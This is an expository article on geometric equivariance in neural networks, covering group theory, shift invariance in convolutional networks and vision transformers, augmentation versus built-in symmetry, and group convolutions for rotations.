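# Geometric equivariance in neural networks: what it means for outputs to transform with inputs, and what it buys in generalisation

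## What equivariance means, and the alternatives to building it in

A function is equivariant when a change to its input, such as a shift or a rotation, produces a matching change in its output. Invariance is the special case in which the output stays the same. For example, rotating a sheet of paper with a triangle on it doesn't change the triangle's area, which is invariant, but moves the triangle's centre with the paper, so the centre is equivariant. Machine learning took both terms from mathematics because many of the quantities we want neural networks to predict behave in one of these two ways. A photograph of a cat still shows a cat after a shift to the left, and the forces between a molecule's atoms rotate with the molecule.

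A neural network is itself a function, computed in a series of steps called layers. Adjustable numbers called weights determine what each layer does. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs come close to the right answers on a set of examples called the training set; one pass through this set is an epoch. Researchers then measure the network's error on a test set of examples not used in training. Generalisation means doing well on such new examples. Symmetry can help a network generalise, because a network that treats every rotated version of a molecule consistently does not have to learn about each version separately. Designers can build that consistency into the layers, or start from an unconstrained model, one without the symmetry built in, and obtain all or most of the symmetry by other means.

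### Groups, actions and the definition

*Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (Cohen and Welling, 2016) defines a symmetry of an object as a transformation that leaves the object unchanged. Applying one symmetry after another gives a symmetry, and so does reversing one. A set of transformations with these properties is a symmetry group, and it always contains the identity, the transformation that does nothing. The rotations of three-dimensional space form a group, but the rotations by at most 90 degrees do not, because two 60-degree turns about the same axis make a 120-degree turn. Groups differ greatly in size. A square image has four rotations that map its pixel grid onto itself, a list of n items has n! reorderings, and three-dimensional space has infinitely many rotations.

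A group action is the rule for what each transformation in a group does to a given kind of data. The same rotation moves the pixels of an image, changes the coordinates of the atoms in a molecule, and leaves a temperature unchanged. We write gx for the result of applying transformation g to input x. The orbit of x is the set of all gx for g in the group.

A function f is equivariant if, for every g in the group and every input x,

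f(gx) = g f(x).

The left side of the equation applies the transformation before the function, and the right side applies it after. The letter g may stand for different operations on the two sides, because the input and output may be different kinds of object. Esteves (2020), in *Theoretical Aspects of Group Equivariant Neural Networks*, gives the two operations separate symbols and mentions that some authors use "equivariant" only when the operations are the same, and "covariant" otherwise. If g does nothing to the output, the equation becomes f(gx) = f(x), which is invariance.

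### A signal on a circle

Suppose six sensors stand in a ring and give the readings x = (0, 5, 1, 0, 0, 0), with the first sensor next to the last. The group consists of the six shifts around the ring, counting the shift by zero places. Let f subtract from each reading the one before it, y_i = x_i − x_(i−1), where the first entry uses the last as its predecessor. The result is

y = (0, 5, −4, −1, 0, 0).

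Shifting the signal one place to the right gives (0, 0, 5, 1, 0, 0). The differences become (0, 0, 5, −4, −1, 0), which is y shifted one place to the right. Taking differences is therefore equivariant. The largest entry of y is still 5, so the maximum is invariant.

Multiplying each entry by its position has neither property. It turns the original signal into (0, 10, 3, 0, 0, 0) and the shifted one into (0, 0, 15, 4, 0, 0). The second list is neither identical to the first nor a shifted copy of it.

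The difference map is equivariant to shifts because it applies the same two weights, +1 to an entry and −1 to its predecessor, at every place on the ring. An arbitrary linear layer from six numbers to six numbers has 36 weights. Jegelka and Tahmasebi (2025), in the conference tutorial *Recent developments in geometric machine learning*, show that if such a layer is equivariant to shifts, weights that link places at the same distance around the ring must be equal, which leaves only six free weights. Ordinary image networks share weights in this way through convolution, and Cohen and Welling's group convolution extends this from shifts to rotations and reflections.

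Equivariant layers can be stacked. If f₁ and f₂ are both equivariant, then

f₂(f₁(gx)) = f₂(g f₁(x)), because f₁ is equivariant,
f₂(g f₁(x)) = g f₂(f₁(x)), because f₂ is.

A designer can thus check the layers one at a time, as long as the action on each layer's output is also the action on the next layer's input. Adding an invariant step at the end, such as an average or a histogram of the last layer's values, makes the whole network invariant, as *On the Generalization of Equivariance and Convolution in Neural Networks* (2018) points out. The difference map followed by the maximum is a small example of this design. *Geometric Deep Learning* (2021) gives a general version, with equivariant layers that each combine nearby values, steps that coarsen the resolution, and a final global invariant operation.

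An equivariant network also cannot single out one sensor on the ring when all the sensors have the same reading, even if the task requires a choice. The signal (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1), for example, does not change under any shift. If gx = x, then f(x) = f(gx) = g f(x), so the output cannot change under the shift either. Jegelka and Tahmasebi mention small perturbations of the weights as one way around this limitation.

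### Sorting tasks by their output

Whether a task calls for invariance or for equivariance depends on what the network must return.

| Task | Output | What happens to the right output when the input turns |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification | One label | Nothing: invariant |
| Energy of a molecule | One number | Nothing: invariant |
| Segmentation | A label for every pixel | The map of labels turns with the image: equivariant |
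| Object detection | A label and a box around each object | The label stays, the box turns |
| Forces in a molecule | One arrow per atom | The arrows turn with the molecule: equivariant |
| Pose of an object | Position and orientation | Both turn with the object: equivariant |

In object detection, the output action treats parts of the output differently. Gerken, Aronsson and colleagues (2021), in *Geometric Deep Learning and Equivariant Neural Networks*, describe the output at each pixel as a list of class probabilities, which a rotation leaves unchanged, and three vectors that it rotates, one for a corner of the box and two for its sides. For pose, invariance would be a mistake, since an invariant network returns the same orientation for every rotated copy of the object.

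A network that outputs an invariant energy also supplies equivariant forces. The force on an atom is the negative derivative of the energy with respect to the atom's position, so it points in the direction in which the energy falls most steeply. If rotating the molecule leaves the energy unchanged, that direction must rotate with the molecule. Jegelka and Tahmasebi note that the software that computes derivatives for training can also compute these forces with no extra design work.

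### Why invariant labels need equivariant layers

Cohen and Welling explain that making every layer invariant fails even when the final answer is invariant, because a network cannot determine whether features are in the right arrangement once it has discarded their positions. For example, a detector that detects only whether two eyes, a nose and a mouth are present somewhere in an image gives the same output for a face and for a jumble of its parts.

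The same loss can occur with the ring of sensors. No shift turns (0, 5, 1, 0, 0, 0) into (0, 5, 0, 0, 1, 0), so an invariant network can give the two signals different labels. But if its first layer keeps only the largest reading and the total, both signals become the pair 5 and 6, and no later layer can separate them. The difference map keeps the arrangement. It sends the second signal to (0, 5, −5, 0, 1, −1), so a final invariant step that takes the smallest entry gives −5 for this signal and −4 for the first.

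Networks for molecules have this problem in three dimensions. Many of them treat a molecule as a graph, with atoms as points and links between some pairs, and pass information along the links. An invariant version may use the lengths of the links but not their directions. A chain of four points joined by links of equal length can bend into a U or a Z, and the three lengths are the same in both. Experiments in *On the Expressive Power of Sparse Geometric MPNNs* (2024) used two pairs of such chains. The chains in each pair had the same link lengths but different shapes, and equivariant networks told them apart while invariant networks did not.

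The gap closes when the graph has more links. In those experiments, all the invariant networks succeeded once every point was linked to all points within three steps along the chain. A thesis, *Improving fine-grained expressivity of graph neural networks* (2026), shows more generally that, for almost all inputs, an equivariant network can separate different shapes as long as the graph is in one piece, while an invariant network also needs the graph to be rigid, meaning that its link lengths fix the entire shape. So the disadvantage of invariant layers comes from leaving links out, which designers do because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of atoms. *A Survey of Geometric Graph Neural Networks* (2024) adds that equivariant layers are also practical because tasks such as molecular simulation need equivariant outputs anyway.

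### Four ways to obtain a symmetry

The layers of an equivariant architecture preserve the symmetry for any values of the weights, so the guarantee holds before and after training, even on inputs unlike anything in the training set. Wang (2026), in *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group*, proves that if the system under study also has the symmetry, and the action on the network's internal description preserves lengths, the prediction error is the same over the whole orbit. In Wang's experiments, small models learned to predict the next state of moving objects from a limited range of orientations. The equivariant model's error stayed constant on all other orientations. In three dimensions, an unconstrained model's error was about 17 times as large on the worst unseen orientation as on the ones it was trained on.

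The equivariant model's error is constant across orientations, but it can still be large. Its squared error in three dimensions was 0.43 times the error from predicting no change at all, and on familiar orientations the larger unconstrained model did at least as well. These were laptop-scale experiments, so the factor of 17 can't be assumed to hold for large networks. The error of a large equivariant network would still be constant across orientations, because that follows from the proof.

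The main drawbacks of an equivariant architecture are the extra design effort and slower computation. Dym, Lawrence and Siegel (2024), in *Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization*, observe that each group action needs its own custom layers, so engineering experience from other networks carries over poorly, and that common building blocks are slow to compute. Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, point out that an exactly symmetric network is too restrictive for data in which noise or a coarse grid makes the symmetry only approximate.

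Data augmentation leaves the network unchanged and trains it on randomly transformed copies of the examples, with the targets transformed to match. For example, a rotated molecule comes with rotated forces, and a rotated cat keeps the same label. The method works with any architecture and adds no computation at prediction time. It doesn't guarantee equivariance on any particular input, so researchers measure the equivariance error, the difference between f(gx) and g f(x). When Wang trained the unconstrained models on rotations from the whole group, the ratio between unfamiliar and familiar orientations fell to between 1.06 and 1.46, depending on the task. Augmentation therefore gives most of the benefit, but never exact symmetry. It is pointless for a network that is already exactly equivariant. *Incorporating Symmetry into Deep Dynamics Models for Improved Generalization* (2020) gives a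 short proof that an example and its transformed copy push such a network's weights in the same direction.

Tahmasebi, Weber and Jegelka (2026), in *Data Augmentation*, work out how many transformations augmentation needs in classical regression, where the model is a weighted sum of r fixed functions. If the invariant functions among all such sums form a space of dimension r_inv, a random sample of the order of r/r_inv transformations achieves the same rate of learning as the whole group. For example, suppose the model is a linear function of six readings and every reordering of the readings is a symmetry. Then r is 6 and r_inv is 1, since only multiples of the total are invariant, so the sample size is of the order of 6, although the group has 720 members. They also prove that, for a sufficiently rich class of functions, exact invariance requires the whole group.

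That theorem doesn't cover neural networks, for which the answer depends on the symmetry. Santos-Escriche and colleagues trained a small transformer, a general-purpose architecture in which all parts of the input exchange information, to classify three-dimensional shapes. A few transformed copies of each shape were enough for shifts and changes of scale, and rotations took somewhat more. Combinations of these were harder to learn. Transformations that distort angles were the hardest, and accuracy on them was lower even with many copies.

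Group averaging acts after training. It runs the model on every transformed copy of one input, undoes the transformation on each output, and takes the mean:

f̄(x) = (1/|G|) Σ g⁻¹ f(gx),

where |G| is the number of transformations in the group, the sum runs over all of them, and g⁻¹ is the reverse of g. The averaged model is exactly equivariant, however lopsided f was. On the ring, averaging the map that multiplied each entry by its position gives every entry each of the multipliers 1 to 6 in turn. Their mean is 3.5, so the new map sends x to (0, 17.5, 3.5, 0, 0, 0) and treats all positions alike.

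Averaging takes one run of the model per transformation, so for an infinite group the average can only be estimated from random samples. Zhou, Foit and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing Symmetries on Pre-trained ML Models for Physics*, applied the method to published networks that forecast physical simulations. For a fluid full of rod-like particles, they averaged over the eight rotations and reflections of a square. This reduced the error ten steps into a forecast from 0.938 to 0.594, on a scale where 1 is no better than predicting the mean. For turbulent layers of gas, they sampled from the infinite group of sideways shifts. With one random shift per step, the error on the first step rose from 0.142 to 0.171, and with eight it was 0.144. By the fifth step, the error with eight shifts was 0.306, compared with 0.350 for the original network.

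Canonicalisation takes less computation. It turns each input to one standard pose, runs the model once, and turns the result back if the output should be equivariant. *Training or Architecture?* (2021) describes this construction as selecting one element of the orbit. For the ring signal, the standard pose could put the largest reading first, which makes x into (5, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0). Multiplying by position gives (5, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0), and shifting back gives (0, 5, 2, 0, 0, 0). Every shifted version of x leads to the same result, shifted by the same amount. Any existing network can serve as the model.

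The main weakness of using a standard pose is that a tiny change in the input may produce a large change in the output. The signal (0, 5, 1, 0, 4.99, 0) has the standard form (5, 1, 0, 4.99, 0, 0), but if the fifth reading rises from 4.99 to 5.01, the standard form jumps to (5.01, 0, 0, 5, 1, 0). Choosing a different rule does not always fix this. Dym and colleagues prove that every rule for standardising the rotation of a cloud of points has such jumps if the cloud has at least as many points as the space has dimensions. The same holds for standardising the order of points in two or more dimensions. Shifts in open space can be standardised without jumps by subtracting the average position.

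These jumps need not ruin a trained model. *Sparse Data Augmentation for Optimization with Provable Guarantees* (2026) cites work in which the complete model stays well behaved although the standardising step does not, which can happen if the network has learned to give matching answers on both sides of a jump. Standardising can also be hard to compute, and Jegelka and Tahmasebi note that it is not always easy for graphs. Finding a standard form for every graph is at least as hard as deciding whether two graphs are the same apart from the numbering of their points, because comparing their standard forms would settle that question. Some inputs have no single standard form, so *A Canonicalization Perspective on Invariant and Equivariant Learning* (2024) defines the standard form as a set that may have several members. Frame averaging lies between canonicalisation and full averaging, and averages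 over a few poses chosen to suit the input. Dym and colleagues show that it often has jumps as well, and that giving the poses unequal weights can remove them.

### Two assumptions that often run together

Zhou and colleagues recall a theorem that group averaging cannot raise a model's expected squared error. The error falls by exactly the average squared difference between the model f and its group average f̄. The theorem has two conditions. People arguing for the other methods often rely on the same two without separating them, but Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues (2025) separate them in *To Augment or Not to Augment?*.

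The first assumption is that the true function the network tries to learn is equivariant. If it is not, an equivariant network cannot match it, and augmentation trains the model on false targets. The second assumption is that x and gx are equally likely inputs. A baseball in a photograph may have any orientation, but a coffee mug usually stands upright. An upside-down mug is still a mug, so the true function is invariant even though the input distribution is not.

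The assumption about inputs fails when some orientations are more common than others. This doesn't make any answer wrong, but it can make orientation informative. Handwritten 6s and 9s look much alike after a half turn, so people tell them apart by which way up they are. Lawrence and colleagues count these as distinct digits with a similar shape, so in their terms the labelling is symmetric and only the distribution of orientations is uneven. A network that must treat all rotations alike can't use this clue, whereas an unconstrained model can, and it also doesn't need to learn about orientations that never occur. Lawrence and colleagues found strong preferred orientations in several standard collections of molecules and three-dimensional shapes, so the assumption does fail in practice.

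Group averaging may not help even when the underlying physical laws are symmetric. One of the simulations that Zhou and colleagues examined was a shear flow, in which neighbouring layers of fluid slide past each other. Its equations and boundary conditions are symmetric, but its starting states are not, and group averaging brought no improvement.

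## Shifted photographs in convolutional networks

Convolutional networks apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image, and their designers wanted the answer not to depend on where an object is. In the 1980s Kunihiko Fukushima, whose neocognitron inspired these networks, argued that shifting the input pattern would not affect the response of the last layer. The argument holds for convolution itself, but not for most networks that use it. In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) shifted photographs by a single pixel, and well-known trained networks changed their labels for between about 5% and almost 30% of the images, depending on the network and the test.

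### Why convolution commutes with shifts

A convolution layer slides a small array of weights, called a filter, over the image. At each position p it multiplies the pixels around p by the filter's weights and adds up the products. If x(y) is the brightness at position y, and w(d) is the weight for a pixel at displacement d from the filter's centre, the output is

(w ⋆ x)(p) = Σ_y w(y − p) x(y),

where the sum runs over all positions y. The difference map on the ring of sensors is a convolution with w(0) = 1, w(−1) = −1 and all other weights zero.

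Shifting the image by t gives a new image gx with (gx)(y) = x(y − t). Its output is

(w ⋆ gx)(p) = Σ_y w(y − p) x(y − t).

Since the sum runs over all positions, replacing y by y + t only changes the order of the terms:

Σ_y w(y + t − p) x(y) = Σ_y w(y − (p − t)) x(y) = (w ⋆ x)(p − t).

The last expression is the original output shifted by t, so convolution is equivariant to shifts for any weights. The proof requires that the weight depend only on the displacement y − p and that the image have no edge where terms could drop out of the sum.

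A real layer has many filters, each producing an output image called a feature map. Convolutions are separated by a nonlinear step, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. This step treats each position separately, so it also commutes with shifts by whole pixels. A common last step, global average pooling, averages each feature map over all positions. This average is invariant because a shift only moves the values around. Azulay and Weiss point out that a network made of these parts alone gives the same answer however an image is shifted, even if the image is unlike any in the training set.

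Using the same filter everywhere also greatly reduces the number of weights. Suppose a layer turns a 32 × 32 greyscale image into one feature map of the same size. A fully connected layer, which links every input to every output, needs 1,024 × 1,024 weights, or about a million. If each output depends only on a 3 × 3 window but has its own weights, the number falls to 9,216. Sharing one filter among all windows reduces it to 9, however large the image is.

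Many older networks end in fully connected layers, which lose both the saving in weights and the translation symmetry that convolution provides. VGG-16, a widely used network from 2014, has about 138 million weights, most of them in these layers. In *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs*, Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026) replaced them with global average pooling and one small layer, which reduced the network to about 14 million weights. They tested shifts of up to 50 pixels on photographs from 160 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The average relative loss in performance fell from 0.09 with the original design to 0.05 with pooling. Some loss remained because the network still discards positions before the last layer.

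### Subsampling

Most convolutional networks reduce the resolution of their feature maps several times by subsampling, which usually means keeping every second position in each direction. This cuts the next layer's computation by a factor of four and lets later filters cover more of the picture. But shifting the picture by one pixel changes which values the network keeps.

The ring of sensors shows the fault. The difference map gave y = (0, 5, −4, −1, 0, 0). Keeping the first, third and fifth entries leaves (0, −4, 0), whose maximum is 0. After a shift by one place, y becomes (0, 0, 5, −4, −1, 0), and the same positions hold (0, 5, −1), whose maximum is 5. The maximum should have stayed the same under the shift.

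A shift by two places does no harm because the kept values move by one place. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, observed that each further halving of the resolution inside a trained network doubled the distance between harmless shifts. In InceptionResNetV2, the combined subsampling factor is 60 in each direction, so Azulay and Weiss expect exact invariance for only one shift in 3,600.

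The underlying problem is aliasing. Samples describe a signal completely if there are at least two for each cycle of its finest detail. Detail too fine for the sample spacing shows up as a false coarse pattern, which is why wheels in films sometimes seem to turn backwards. Azulay and Weiss prove that if a feature map has no such detail, the average over the kept positions is the same for every shift.

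Engineers have long blurred signals to remove fine detail before subsampling them, but neural networks mostly omitted this step. Max-pooling, a popular layer, takes the largest value in a small window that moves two pixels at a time. Zhang split this layer into two steps, first taking the maximum at every position and then keeping every second position in each direction, and put a blur between them.

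On the ring, a blur with weights 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 turns the kept entries into (1.25, −1, −0.25) for the original signal and (0, 1.5, −1.5) for the shifted one. The totals of the kept entries, which were −4 and 4 before the blur, are now both 0. The maximum, which is a nonlinear function of the entries, still differs between the two signals. It is 1.25 for the original and 1.5 for the shifted one, so the blur has reduced the gap from 5 to 0.25.

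Azulay and Weiss give a similar example for the nonlinear steps inside a network. They blur and subsample a single spike in two neighbouring positions, which gives (0, 4, 4, 0) and (1, 6, 1, 0), both with a total of 8. If the next step keeps only values above 5, the totals become 0 and 6. Nonlinear steps can create new fine detail after the blur has removed the old, so whether a blurred network is invariant depends on its learned weights.

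*Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020) describes a repair that needs no blur and uses the values in the feature map to choose which positions to keep. For example, the rule could be to keep whichever half of the entries has the larger sum of absolute values. For y, this keeps (5, −1, 0) rather than (0, −4, 0), and for the shifted signal it keeps (0, 5, −1), so the maximum is 5 both times. The method is a form of canonicalisation inside the network. It is exact for whole-pixel shifts that wrap around the edge, but not for half-pixel shifts, which change the values themselves.

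### Borders

The proof for convolution assumed an image without edges. At the border of a photograph, part of the filter hangs over the edge, and designers usually pad the image by filling in the missing pixels with zeros. For example, a filter might subtract from each entry the one before it. Applied to the row (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1), this filter gives zero everywhere if the row forms a ring, with the last entry coming before the first. If a zero is placed before the first entry instead, the result is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), where the 1 marks the left edge. Each further layer can carry this mark one place inwards, so a deep network can compute how far a pixel is from the border. *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?* (Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert, 2023) cites earlier work in which some kinds of padding disrupted shift equivariance and networks stored location in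 separate feature maps.

Camera movement is not an exact symmetry of pictures, even if a network handles the border perfectly. When a camera turns slightly, a strip of the scene leaves the picture on one side and a new strip enters on the other. The picture alone does not contain enough information to undo this, so such movements do not act on pictures as a group. Researchers therefore test networks with either circular shifts or crops. Circular shifts, in which pixels that leave on one side return on the other, form a group but produce unnatural pictures. Crops taken at slightly different places in a larger photograph are closer to what a camera does.

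Success on circular shifts doesn't fully carry over to crops. *Lost in Translation* (Shifman and Weiss, 2024) tested a convolutional network with a guarantee for circular shifts, using its internal description of each photograph to find the most similar picture among 1,300 of the same class. For about 10% of the photographs, moving the crop by one pixel in the worst direction changed the closest match.

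### How often small shifts change the label

Azulay and Weiss tested six networks from two software libraries on 1,000 random ImageNet photographs. In the mildest test, they cut a square out of each photograph, as in training, and moved the square by one pixel diagonally. The top label changed for 5% to 14% of the images. In a harsher test, they shrank each photograph to about 100 pixels, placed it on a black background and moved it by one pixel. The top label changed for 11% to 29% of the images. The often-quoted figure of 30% therefore comes from small pictures in black frames, which the networks had not been trained on.

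Zhang's blur helped only modestly on ImageNet. For ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, two random shifts of the same image received the same label 89.2% of the time without the blur and 91.3% with the recommended one. Doubling the number of layers raised this agreement by only 0.6 points. The blur also raised accuracy from 76.2% to 77.0%, even though blurring removes information. In their own tests of the blurred networks, Azulay and Weiss found that shifting a small picture by one pixel in a black frame still changed the label about 15% of the time.

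Later networks are more stable, but not invariant. Shifman and Weiss moved crops by one pixel and found that labels stayed the same for 94% to 98% of random shifts in ResNet-50, the newer convolutional network ConvNeXt, and OpenCLIP and DINOv2, two vision transformers trained on very large image collections. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and combines information across them. It usually adds a positional encoding, a set of numbers marking where each patch came from. It therefore has no built-in shift symmetry, but DINOv2 was about as stable as a convolutional network of similar accuracy. Under the worst one-pixel shift, the label stayed the same for 94.4% of the images with the large ConvNeXt and 93.5% with DINOv2.

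In *Alias-Free ViT*, Michaeli and Soudry (2025) made a transformer that is almost exactly equivariant to shifts. They started from XCiT, in which attention, the step that exchanges information, compares whole feature maps instead of patches. It multiplies two maps position by position and adds up the products. A shift moves both maps together, so the sum does not change. The network uses these sums as weights for mixing the maps, so shifting the maps shifts the result by the same amount. Michaeli and Soudry removed the positional encoding and filtered out fine detail around each subsampling step and most nonlinear steps. They trained this network on ImageNet alongside the original XCiT and a version with adaptive subsampling, and tested all three with circular shifts.

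| Version of XCiT-Small | Accuracy | Same label, whole-pixel shift | Same label, half-pixel shift | Accuracy under the worst whole-pixel shift, up to 6 pixels each way | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.0% | 91.4% | 89.8% | 70.9% | 69 hours |
| Adaptive subsampling | 81.3% | 100.0% | 94.0% | 81.3% | 98 hours |
| Alias-free | 81.8% | 99.5% | 99.4% | 81.3% | 487 hours |

The built-in symmetry did not improve accuracy on ordinary test images, but it added about ten points when an adversary could choose the shift. The alias-free version took seven times as long to train. The guarantee no longer applies to realistic crops, but the alias-free network still did better on them than XCiT and three other transformer designs. The plain vision transformer lost the most accuracy on these crops, but it did better than the designs that mix attention with convolutional features on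 shifts by fractions of a pixel.

Another method takes less computation and works on trained networks without changing them. Shifman and Weiss score every slightly smaller crop of the input image by a fixed rule and pass only the highest-scoring crop to the network. Two images that differ by a small shift share most of their crops, so the same crop usually scores highest in both, even if the scores come from a random filter. For DINOv2, this raised the share of predicted labels that stayed the same under the worst one-pixel shift from 93.5% to 98.7%, but lowered accuracy from 84.1% to 82.7%.

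### Equivariance that networks learn

Counting changed labels misses smaller changes in the output. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, use a finer measure. They shift the input slightly, run the network, undo the shift on the output, and compare the result with the output for the original input. Dividing the difference by the size of the shift, and letting that size go to zero, gives the Lie derivative:

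L f(x) = lim_(t→0) [g_t⁻¹ f(g_t x) − f(x)] / t,

where g_t is a shift by t. It is zero everywhere if the network is equivariant to such shifts, and its average squared size serves as an equivariance error. Because it obeys the chain rule of calculus, it can also be split into contributions from the separate layers.

Gruver and colleagues measured equivariance error in 410 published image classifiers. More accurate models had smaller errors, and at the same accuracy, convolutional networks did not differ significantly from the others, which included vision transformers. Tests with shifts of up to 10 pixels gave similar trends. A layer-by-layer analysis showed that much of the error in convolutional networks came from subsampling and nonlinear steps, which explains why convolution brought so little advantage. Transformers also have nonlinear steps, and cutting an image into patches is a coarse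 kind of subsampling.

The 410 models differ in many ways at once, so a correlation among them cannot establish the cause. Comparisons within one design are more informative. Zhang's blur reduced the error of ResNet-50, but larger models, more data and newer training methods often reduced it more. Better training alone improved ResNeXt-50, a close relative of ResNet-50, by about as much as the blur improved ResNet-50. The new training included blending images and pasting pieces of one into another, which has no obvious connection with shifts.

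Augmentation also changes a network's internal feature maps. Bruintjes and colleagues trained a 44-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and compared the feature maps of shifted images with shifted feature maps of the original images. Training on random crops, which amount to random shifts, raised the agreement in the middle and late layers and in the final output, but not in the early layers. Training with mirror images or pasted pieces had no such effect.

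Augmentation may have had little room to improve the early layers. *SEIS* (Lin, Farrahi and Cai, 2026) scored how well the spatial pattern in a layer survives a transformation, from 0 to 1. In an 18-layer convolutional network, the score was about 0.95 in the early layers. In the deep layers, it was about 0.45 without augmentation and 0.62 with it. Augmentation also raised a separate score for invariance in the deepest layer from 0.28 to 0.41, so both properties improved. The transformations combined shifts with small rotations and changes of size, so these scores do not isolate the effect of shifts.

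The architecture affects the inner layers even where the final answers are equally stable. Bruintjes and colleagues found more shift equivariance in the early and middle layers of four convolutional networks than in a vision transformer and a related design. This matters to people who use the inner features directly, for instance to divide an image into regions.

In *What DINO saw*, Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues (2026) took 100 microscope images of materials, which look much the same everywhere, and tried to predict each patch's position from its features with a simple linear formula. For DINOv2, the formula explained at least 80% of the variation in position. Its successor DINOv3 also had a bias towards position, although its encoding uses only the relative positions of patches. CLIP and other transformers trained with labels or captions had much less of this bias. All of these models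 have a similar basic architecture, which suggests that the training objective plays a large part. Pawlowsky and colleagues also changed the architecture, replacing the positional encoding with a rule that depends only on the distance between patches. After a little further training, the features were more uniform and largely kept their usefulness.

### Built-in symmetry compared with augmentation

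Zhang's experiments on CIFAR-10 allow the most direct comparison because they vary architecture and augmentation separately. They used a version of VGG, and all the test shifts were circular.

| | Same label for two random shifts | Accuracy on shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| Neither blur nor augmentation | 88.1% | 87.4% |
| Augmentation only | 96.6% | 93.8% |
| Strongest blur only | 98.1% | 93.0% |
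| Both | 98.8% | 93.2% |

Either method alone gave nearly all of the accuracy gain, and adding the blur to augmentation lowered accuracy by 0.6 points. The blur alone gave better consistency than augmentation alone. It added only about 12% to the time for one prediction, whereas group averaging over every shift of these small images would multiply the time by 1,024. Consistency fell when Zhang let the network adjust the blur weights during training, so training did not find the best blur by itself.

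Augmentation has another weakness, which does not show up on ordinary test sets. Photographers tend to put their subject in the middle and at a certain size. Almost all the Tibetan terrier images in ImageNet, for example, are centred close-ups of the dog's face. A network can fit such pictures, and shifted copies of them, without learning to recognise a small dog in a corner. Azulay and Weiss scored how closely each test image resembled its ten nearest neighbours in the training set. A one-pixel shift almost never changed the predicted label for the images most similar to their neighbours, but changed it nearly 30% of the time for the least similar. In separate experiments on CIFAR-10, augmentation helped mainly for the range of sizes and positions it covered.

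A convolutional network with no subsampling does not have this weakness. Azulay and Weiss trained one on CIFAR-10, and its predictions did not change under any of the shifts they tried, even for pictures at sizes that were not in its training data. Its accuracy was about 80%, the same as a similar network with subsampling. This design requires too much computation to use on large photographs.

Training explains most of the stability of current image models on ordinary photographs, since convolution with ordinary subsampling is only nominally equivariant to shifts, and vision transformers without this symmetry are just as stable at the same accuracy. A symmetry that actually holds through all the layers protects against the worst shift and extends to unusual pictures, which augmentation has not achieved. However, it has added little or no accuracy on standard tests once the network has trained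 on shifted images.

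## Rotated digits and the group convolution

Ordinary convolution commutes with shifts but not with rotations. *GC-LIF* (2026), a paper on networks modelled on nerve cells, tested ordinary convolutional networks on five collections of small images. The networks were trained without rotated images, and their accuracy fell by 19 to 59 percentage points when the test images could have any of four orientations. In 2016, Cohen and Welling had proposed a remedy, the group convolution, and tested it on handwritten digits rotated by random angles. Later researchers have often used these digits to compare networks of this kind.

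### Why one filter is not enough

Let R be a quarter turn anticlockwise about the origin and Rx the turned image, so that (Rx)(y) = x(R⁻¹y). The proof for shifts renamed the positions in the sum. The same step works here because a quarter turn maps the pixel grid onto itself:

(w ⋆ Rx)(p) = Σ_y w(y − p) x(R⁻¹y)
= Σ_y w(Ry − p) x(y)
= Σ_y w(R(y − R⁻¹p)) x(y).

The last line has the weights w(Rd) where the original output rotated by R would have w(d). These are the weights of the same filter rotated back by a quarter turn. Rotating the image and then applying w therefore gives the same result as applying the rotated-back filter to the original image and then rotating the output. Convolution with w is equivariant to quarter turns only if w is unchanged by a quarter turn.

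For example, suppose a filter adds up a pixel, the pixel above it and the pixel to its right. On a black image with a white L of the same three-pixel shape, its largest output is 3. After a quarter turn of the L, the filter covers at most two white pixels at once, so its largest output is 2.

An ordinary network can learn rotated copies of the same filter. Cohen and Welling point out that the stack of feature maps these filters produce is then equivariant, although no single feature map is. But the network has to learn separate weights for each copy.

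### Building the group convolution

The group convolution makes the turned copies itself. Its first layer applies each filter in all four orientations and stores the results in four planes, numbered by the quarter turns s = 0, 1, 2, 3:

(w ⋆ x)(p, s) = Σ_y w(R⁻ˢ(y − p)) x(y).

A feature map now has a rotation coordinate s as well as a position p. It holds one value for each combination of a whole-pixel shift and a quarter turn. These combinations form a group called p4. For the white L, the largest values in the four planes are (3, 2, 2, 2), so the rotation coordinate records which way the L faces.

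Renaming positions as before shows what a quarter turn of the input does:

(w ⋆ Rx)(p, s) = Σ_y w(R⁻ˢ(Ry − p)) x(y)
= Σ_y w(R¹⁻ˢ(y − R⁻¹p)) x(y)
= (w ⋆ x)(R⁻¹p, s − 1).

Plane s of the new output is plane s − 1 of the old one, rotated by a quarter turn, with old plane 3 becoming new plane 0. The largest values for the turned L are therefore (2, 3, 2, 2). This is the same kind of cyclic shift as on the ring of six sensors, with four places instead of six.

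The second layer receives four planes for every feature map, so its filters need four planes too. A filter w(d, t) has a weight for each displacement d and each turn t, and the layer computes

(w ⋆ f)(p, s) = Σ_t Σ_y w(R⁻ˢ(y − p), t − s) f(y, t),

where t − s wraps around after 3. To make the copy for s = 1, the layer turns all four planes of the filter by a quarter and moves each one step along the cycle, exactly as a turn of the image does to a feature map. All later layers have the same form.

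Such a filter can detect arrangements of oriented parts. For example, it could respond to an L in plane 0 paired with an L in plane 2 above and to the right of it. These are the lower left and upper right corners of a picture frame. The filter's copy for s = 1 responds to the lower right corner paired with the upper left corner above and to the left of it, so the layer detects the corners on the other diagonal without extra weights.

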